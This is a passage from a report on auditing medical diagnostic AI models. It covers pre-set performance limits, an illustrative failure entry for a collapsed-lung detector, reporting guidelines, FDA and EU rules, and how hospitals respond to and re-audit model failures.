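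The lowest score is a poor basis for choosing a model. It would rank GPT-3.5 Turbo equal to GPT-5, and Claude Opus 4.1 equal to Gemini 2.5 Pro. Yet Claude's standard deviation means it scored zero at most three times in 690, whereas Gemini's figures would allow more than 40 zeros. Feier and colleagues list Claude among the most consistent models, although they treat low minimum scores as a main sign of risk.

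The lowest score also depends on luck and on the size of the test. A model that fails completely in one scenario per 1,000 has about a 50% chance of doing so at least once in a test of 690 scenarios, but only a 10% chance in a test of 100. Two equally safe models could easily get very different lowest scores, and any developer could improve its model's lowest score by running a test with fewer scenarios.

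The scoring adds further doubt because GPT-5 judged its own answers as well as its competitors', and all nine authors work for the company John Snow Labs. Human reviewers found that the automatic scores were too high for kindly worded answers that left out a necessary safety step, mostly in cases such as chest pain, suicidal thoughts and drug interactions. An auditor looking for rare, dangerous errors therefore needs people to check the answers where those errors could occur.

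An audit can use both averages and worst cases if each has its own limit. The auditor can set a minimum for ordinary performance in every group, a maximum rate for severe errors, and a short list of never events. The three verdicts apply to a rate because it has a confidence interval. A larger test narrows that interval instead of making the model look worse. The auditor should also count severe errors separately in each group. Feier and colleagues report 10% to 20% more errors in fairness tasks when they changed patients' demographic details, an increase that an overall rate could hide.

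### Why limits must come before results

Auditors who choose limits after seeing the results can reach almost any verdict. In the four-setting audit, a margin of 13 points instead of 5 would change the mobile unit's verdict from undecided to acceptable. An auditor who wanted to approve the district hospital could drop the minimum and report only the two robustness tests. Each choice might sound reasonable, and readers could not tell that the results had influenced it. A margin calculated from the audit's own data, like Xia's for the similarity of answers, has a similar weakness.

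The IDx-DR trial is a good model for keeping results from influencing the limits. Abràmoff and colleagues fixed the hypotheses, sample size and subgroup analyses in advance. The company froze its software before the trial, and an outside firm held the images and results so the company could not see them until the data were final. The plan also has to state how the limit will be used, as the confusion between 75% and 85% shows. "Sensitivity of at least 85%" could mean that the measured figure must reach 85% or that the whole confidence interval must lie above it, and IDx-DR would meet only the first requirement.

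Auditors sometimes learn during an audit that a limit was badly chosen, perhaps because a missed diagnosis turns out to be more dangerous than they thought. They should still report the verdict under the original limit, then give the new limit, the reason for it and the verdict it would produce. The next audit can use the new limit.

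## Reporting a failure and acting on it

A single accuracy figure doesn't much help people who read about a failure. A hospital will usually want to know whether the failure affects it, since it may run a newer version of the model or have sharper x-rays, and the developer will want to reproduce the error before trying to fix it.

### What to put in a failure entry

In reporting their Nigerian experiments, Gabriel and Yusuf did well to name their attack software and its version, give the random seed that selected the images, and put their code and data tables online. But their abstract describes a model trained on a dataset of 85,318 x-rays, when the whole experiment used only 750 of them. Anyone who read only the abstract would overestimate the evidence.

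The invented entry below reports the failure at the rural clinics in the four-setting audit of a detector for collapsed lungs. The sensitivity figures are the same as before, and the other details are new.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model | Version 4.2.1, operating point 0.40, tested 9 to 13 March 2026 |
| Cases | 400 x-rays with a collapsed lung and 1,200 without, from the group's rural clinics, 2022 to 2025. The developer has never held them. |
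| Correct diagnosis | Two radiologists who did not see the model's output. A third settled disagreements. |
| Alteration | Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of 1.5 pixels, on images 1,024 pixels wide, before the product's own processing. About one in ten x-rays from these clinics is at least this blurred. |
| Check on the alteration | On 100 x-rays with a collapsed lung, a radiologist found 96 before blurring and 95 after. |
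| Scoring | A flag counts as positive. A refusal to read an image counts as an error. |
| Repeat runs | Same answer both times on 200 resubmitted x-rays |
| Sensitivity | 372 of 400 (93%) before blurring, 320 of 400 (80%, interval 76% to 84%) after. Lost 60, gained 8. |
| Specificity | 1,104 of 1,200 (92%) before, 1,092 of 1,200 (91%) after. Lost 40, gained 28. |
| Comparison group | Teaching hospital, 1,000 x-rays with a collapsed lung. Lost 30, gained 10. |
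| Limits, fixed 2 February 2026 | Sensitivity at least 85%, drop at most 8 points, difference in drops at most 5 points |
| Verdict | Failure on all three. The drop was 13 points (9.2 to 16.8) and the difference in drops 11 points (7.0 to 15.0). |
| Undecided | Patients over 75: 17 of 22 detected after blurring (77%, interval 57% to 90%) |
| Example errors | Ten lost cases chosen at random, with both versions of each x-ray. Of all 60 lost cases, 41 were small collapses, compared with 70 of the 312 that the model still detected. |
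| Action | A radiologist reads every blurred x-ray the same day. Developer informed 16 March. |

Readers need the counts of lost and gained cases to repeat the exact paired test, because the two percentages alone are not enough. The auditor chose the example errors at random because hand-picked ones tend to be the most striking. The entry includes the comparison with the 312 cases because 41 small collapses out of 60 would be unremarkable if most of the collapsed lungs in the test were small. Even with that comparison, the pattern is only a lead to investigate. The entry also reports the undecided result in older patients, since readers might otherwise assume that the model had passed in that group.

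When privacy rules prevent the auditor from sharing x-rays, the best alternative is to share the code that blurred them, because another hospital can run it on its own images.

Liu and colleagues recommend that the full audit report include the test results, risk analysis, datasets, plans for reducing risk and final decisions. They also recommend reporting errors to regulators, including near misses. An error caught by a nurse or second reader at one hospital may be missed at another that uses the same model without that check.

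### What the reporting guidelines cover

Reporting guidelines are checklists that journals use to make studies easier to judge. Four recent ones apply to audits of diagnostic models. TRIPOD+AI (2024) is for studies of prediction models and recommends reporting performance with confidence intervals, including in key subgroups. TRIPOD-LLM (2025) adapts TRIPOD+AI to language models and adds details needed to repeat a test, such as the model's version and the prompts. STARD-AI (2025) is for studies of diagnostic accuracy and has items on the dataset and on bias and fairness. STANDING Together (2024) covers the data, such as which patients a dataset includes and leaves out.

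These guidelines cover how to describe a study, not which tests to run, so a team could follow all four without altering any inputs. They also provide no standard format for perturbation results, so two auditors who blur the same x-rays may not report the strength of the blur in comparable terms. Liu and colleagues point out that SPIRIT-AI and CONSORT-AI, older guidelines for clinical trials, do treat error analysis as a minimum requirement. An auditor can combine these checklists with an entry like the one above.

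### How much companies disclose

Most authorised devices come with little public information about patient subgroups. Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, read the public summaries of 691 devices that the FDA had cleared by July 2023. Only 60 summaries (8.7%) gave separate results for any group of patients. Of these, 49 did so by sex, 37 by age and 17 by race or ethnicity. The share rose from 2.5% for devices cleared before 2021 to 19.3% for later ones. But only 24% of all the summaries gave even an overall sensitivity.

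*Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) reported higher figures. Of 505 devices with a clinical study, 28.7% had some information on sex subgroups and 23.2% on age subgroups. The two reviews don't conflict, because these shares exclude devices without a clinical study, and "information" could mean the number of women in the study rather than the model's accuracy for them.

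*Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reports that 15.5% of summaries for devices authorised in 2024 gave patients' race or ethnicity. *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* reports that none of 20 products approved in Japan came with results by age, sex or ethnicity. Three had results by make of scanner, including a lung nodule detector with a sensitivity of 65% on GE equipment and 69% on Canon's. Europe has no public list of authorised AI devices from which to make a similar count.

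Published studies don't fill the gap. *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI* found no clear sign that newer studies were more likely to include subgroup results. The review also shows how much an overall figure can hide. If every missed case belonged to one group, that group's sensitivity would be

lowest possible sensitivity = 1 − (1 − overall sensitivity) / group's share of patients with the disease

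With an overall sensitivity of 84% and women making up 47% of patients with the disease, sensitivity in women could be as low as 66%. In a group making up 14% of these patients, it could be zero. Such extremes are unlikely, but a hospital that knows only the overall figure can't rule them out.

### What the law requires

In the United States, the most relevant document is still a draft. FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) sets out what companies should submit when they apply to sell an AI device, and it is not binding. The FDA recommends that companies:

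- fix the criteria for success and failure, and a plan for subgroup analysis, before the study
- report results by sex, age, race, ethnicity, site and equipment, with confidence intervals, and put them in the device's labelling
- test robustness to "reasonably foreseeable changes in input data", to an extent that depends on the risk
- explain any difference between the version they tested and the version they sell.

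This would cover much of what an audit needs, but there are gaps. The recommendations don't say which changes to inputs to test or how strong to make them. Subgroups need enough patients for a firm conclusion only if the company makes a specific claim about them; otherwise, "reasonable numbers" are enough. Companies can also leave trade secrets out of the public summary.

Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the FDA has made finishing this guidance a top priority for the fiscal year that began in October 2026. The agency also plans draft guidance on generative AI, which produces text or images. The FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on that subject in August. The paper drew more than 500 comments, according to *GenAI*, a report from RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals.

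Companies must already tell the FDA about deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions linked to their devices. But the FDA clears most AI devices because they are substantially equivalent to an earlier device, and that route doesn't always require new clinical evidence.

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, places firmer duties on developers of high-risk systems. They must use training and test data that represent the people and setting the system is meant for, state the system's accuracy in its instructions, and make it as resilient as possible to errors and faults. The Act sets no minimum figure for representativeness, accuracy or resilience.

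These duties don't apply yet. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as emergency triage. For AI in products already covered by other EU safety laws, the new date is 2 August 2028, and the 2024 Act put most diagnostic software in that category. Meanwhile, developers must meet EU rules on medical devices. According to the review of commercial radiology AI, approval under those rules shows that a product works for its intended use, but not that it is safe for a particular group of patients.

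### Should robustness results be public?

Gabriel and Yusuf argue that voluntary disclosure isn't enough. They say no framework in Nigeria or most of sub-Saharan Africa requires tests of adversarial robustness or of performance across languages before a clinic uses an AI system. They propose three minimum requirements:

1. Every developer publishes an "Adversarial Robustness Map", showing how strong a change to the input has to be before the model fails.
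2. Developers test models on Nigerian Pidgin as people actually speak it, as well as on standard English.
3. Clinics that use a model can see its accuracy separately for each language, way of speaking and group of patients.

They would not allow any clinical AI into use without a published map and a similar profile of its performance across languages.

The best argument for requiring developers to run these tests and publish the results is that the buyers who most need the information are the least able to produce it. Gabriel and Yusuf's work concerns a system that supports community health workers in 264 primary health centres in Oyo State. A centre like that can't blur 400 x-rays and hire radiologists to check them, but the developer can do it once on behalf of all its customers. The American figures also suggest that few companies will publish subgroup results unless they have to.

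In their paper, Gabriel and Yusuf accept that their image test may overstate the risk in practice because it assumed an attacker with full access to the model. A clinic would therefore learn little about its old x-ray machine from a map of adversarial changes, and the map might also help an attacker. A map of ordinary blur, noise and compression would be more useful and less risky to publish.

If a rule required a language profile but set no minimum number of cases, a developer could base the profile on 20 vignettes, like the one in the paper, and a clinic might mistake chance results for real ones. Developers could also train their models to pass tests that use the listed alterations. An independent tester with private cases would reduce both problems.

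Companies would probably object to the cost. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) warns that badly designed rules could delay patients' access to useful tools and discourage investment. The comments concern generative AI in general, not robustness maps, but access matters in a country with one pathologist for every 500,000 people. Banning every model without a map could leave some patients with no diagnosis.

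A narrower rule would keep most of the benefit. Developers would publish results for ordinary alterations and for each language they say the product supports, with the number of cases and confidence intervals. They would give adversarial results to the regulator and hospitals that ask. A product without a Pidgin test could still be sold if its label said it had not been tested in Pidgin.

### Choosing a response

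Liu and colleagues divide the possible responses to a failure by who can carry them out. Developers can retrain the model, move its operating point or change its intended use. Hospitals can add human review, change how staff take the images, or restrict or stop their use of the model.

Fixing the images is the first thing to try when the cause is outside the model. If one worn-out machine produces most of the blurred x-rays, repairing it helps the radiologists too.

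The developer can **retrain the model** by adding real or simulated blurred x-rays to the training data, or by giving more weight to those already there. This deals with the weakness directly, but it is slow and could make the model worse for other patients. The FDA warns of such a trade-off when developers train models to resist attacks. A substantial change may also need the regulator's permission. In the United States, a company can ask for that permission in advance with a predetermined change control plan, which describes future updates and how the company will test them. If the FDA agrees, the company can make the covered changes without a new application for each (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). The FDA issued its final guidance on these plans, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, in August 2025.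 Only 16.7% of the devices authorised in 2024 had such a plan.

**Moving the operating point** takes minutes, but somebody has to deal with the extra false alarms. Suppose a lower operating point raised sensitivity on blurred x-rays from 80% to 88% and cut specificity from 91% to 78%. Among 1,000 blurred x-rays, ten of them with a collapsed lung, the model would find on average 0.8 more cases and raise 129 more false alarms, or about 160 for each extra case. The hospital would also need to check the new setting on fresh cases.

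A radiologist could review the blurred x-rays that the model clears. A tenth of all x-rays are blurred, and reading the ones the model cleared would mean checking about 90 of every 1,000. If the radiologist had to check every cleared x-ray, blurred or not, the model would save little work. The radiologist should read the x-rays before seeing the model's answer, since people tend to go along with a computer's output.

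**Excluding a group** works only if staff can identify the group before the model runs. A technician can spot a blurred x-ray, but nobody can exclude small lung collapses in advance, because the model is used to detect them.

Liu and colleagues advise weighing the harm of continuing to use a model against the harm of suddenly withdrawing it, which may be serious if the hospital has already reassigned the staff who used to do the work. Manufacturers had recalled 40 of the 691 American devices that Lin and colleagues reviewed, 113 times in all. Three quarters of the recalls were for software problems, such as lost scans or wrong doses. None of the examples in the review involves poor performance in one group of patients. Such failures may be rare, but hospitals that don't measure performance by group would be unlikely to notice them.

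### Does exclusion create two tiers of care?

Excluding a group could create the two-tier health system that Liu and colleagues warn about. The effect can last, because if a model is never used for a group's patients, the developer has fewer examples from them for the next version and less commercial reason to improve how it works for them.

But continuing to use the model can also create two tiers of care. Patients with blurred x-rays would get a test that misses 20% of collapsed lungs, while patients at the teaching hospital would get one that misses 6%, though this difference would be harder to see. As in the mobile unit, the choice depends on the care available without the model. If a radiologist can read the x-rays on the same day, exclusion is better. If the only alternative is a three-day wait, it may be better to keep the model and add a warning.

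How the hospital defines the group also matters. "Blurred x-rays" is a better definition than "rural patients" because it is based on the cause of the failure and lets most rural patients keep access to the model. Staff can often retake a blurred x-ray, but a retake doesn't help when the cause is in the patient's body, as with the deformed hips in Adelaide.

An exclusion should have an end date and somebody responsible for ending it. In the meantime, the hospital can run the model on the excluded patients without showing anyone the output. This puts nobody at risk and collects the cases the developer needs for retraining and the auditor needs for the next test.

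### When to repeat the audit

An audit result gradually goes out of date, even if nobody touches the model. The FDA recommends that companies watch for changes in patients, in how common the disease is, in the input data and in how people use the device. Not every change calls for a complete new audit:

| What happened | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| New model version, including one retrained to fix a failure | Every test, partly on new cases |
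| New instructions for a language model | Every test |
| New operating point | Sensitivity and specificity in every group |
| New scanner or image software | Tests on real images from the new equipment |
| New hospital, language or type of patient | Tests in that group, before using the model there |
| A never event, a cluster of similar errors or a hard stop | Review of the errors, then a test of the suspected cause |

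A hospital can check for unannounced updates by submitting the same 100 stored cases every month. If an image model's scores change, something in the system has changed. With a language model, the hospital has to allow for normal run-to-run variation.

The hospital should also set a date for the next audit, in case nothing on the list happens or nobody notices when it does. Windecker and colleagues found that half of the recalls in their review came within 1.2 years of authorisation. Those recalls had many causes, so the figure is only a rough guide, but it is a reason to hold the first repeat audit within a year.

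In a repeat audit, the auditor should keep the same limits and reuse some of the old cases so that the results are comparable. The other cases should be new, because the developer may have used the published errors to retrain the model. Someone also has to be responsible for the audits. According to Liu and colleagues, the Royal Australian and New Zealand College of Radiologists recommends that every imaging department appoint a radiologist with the skills to audit its AI systems regularly, though few clinicians are trained to do this.
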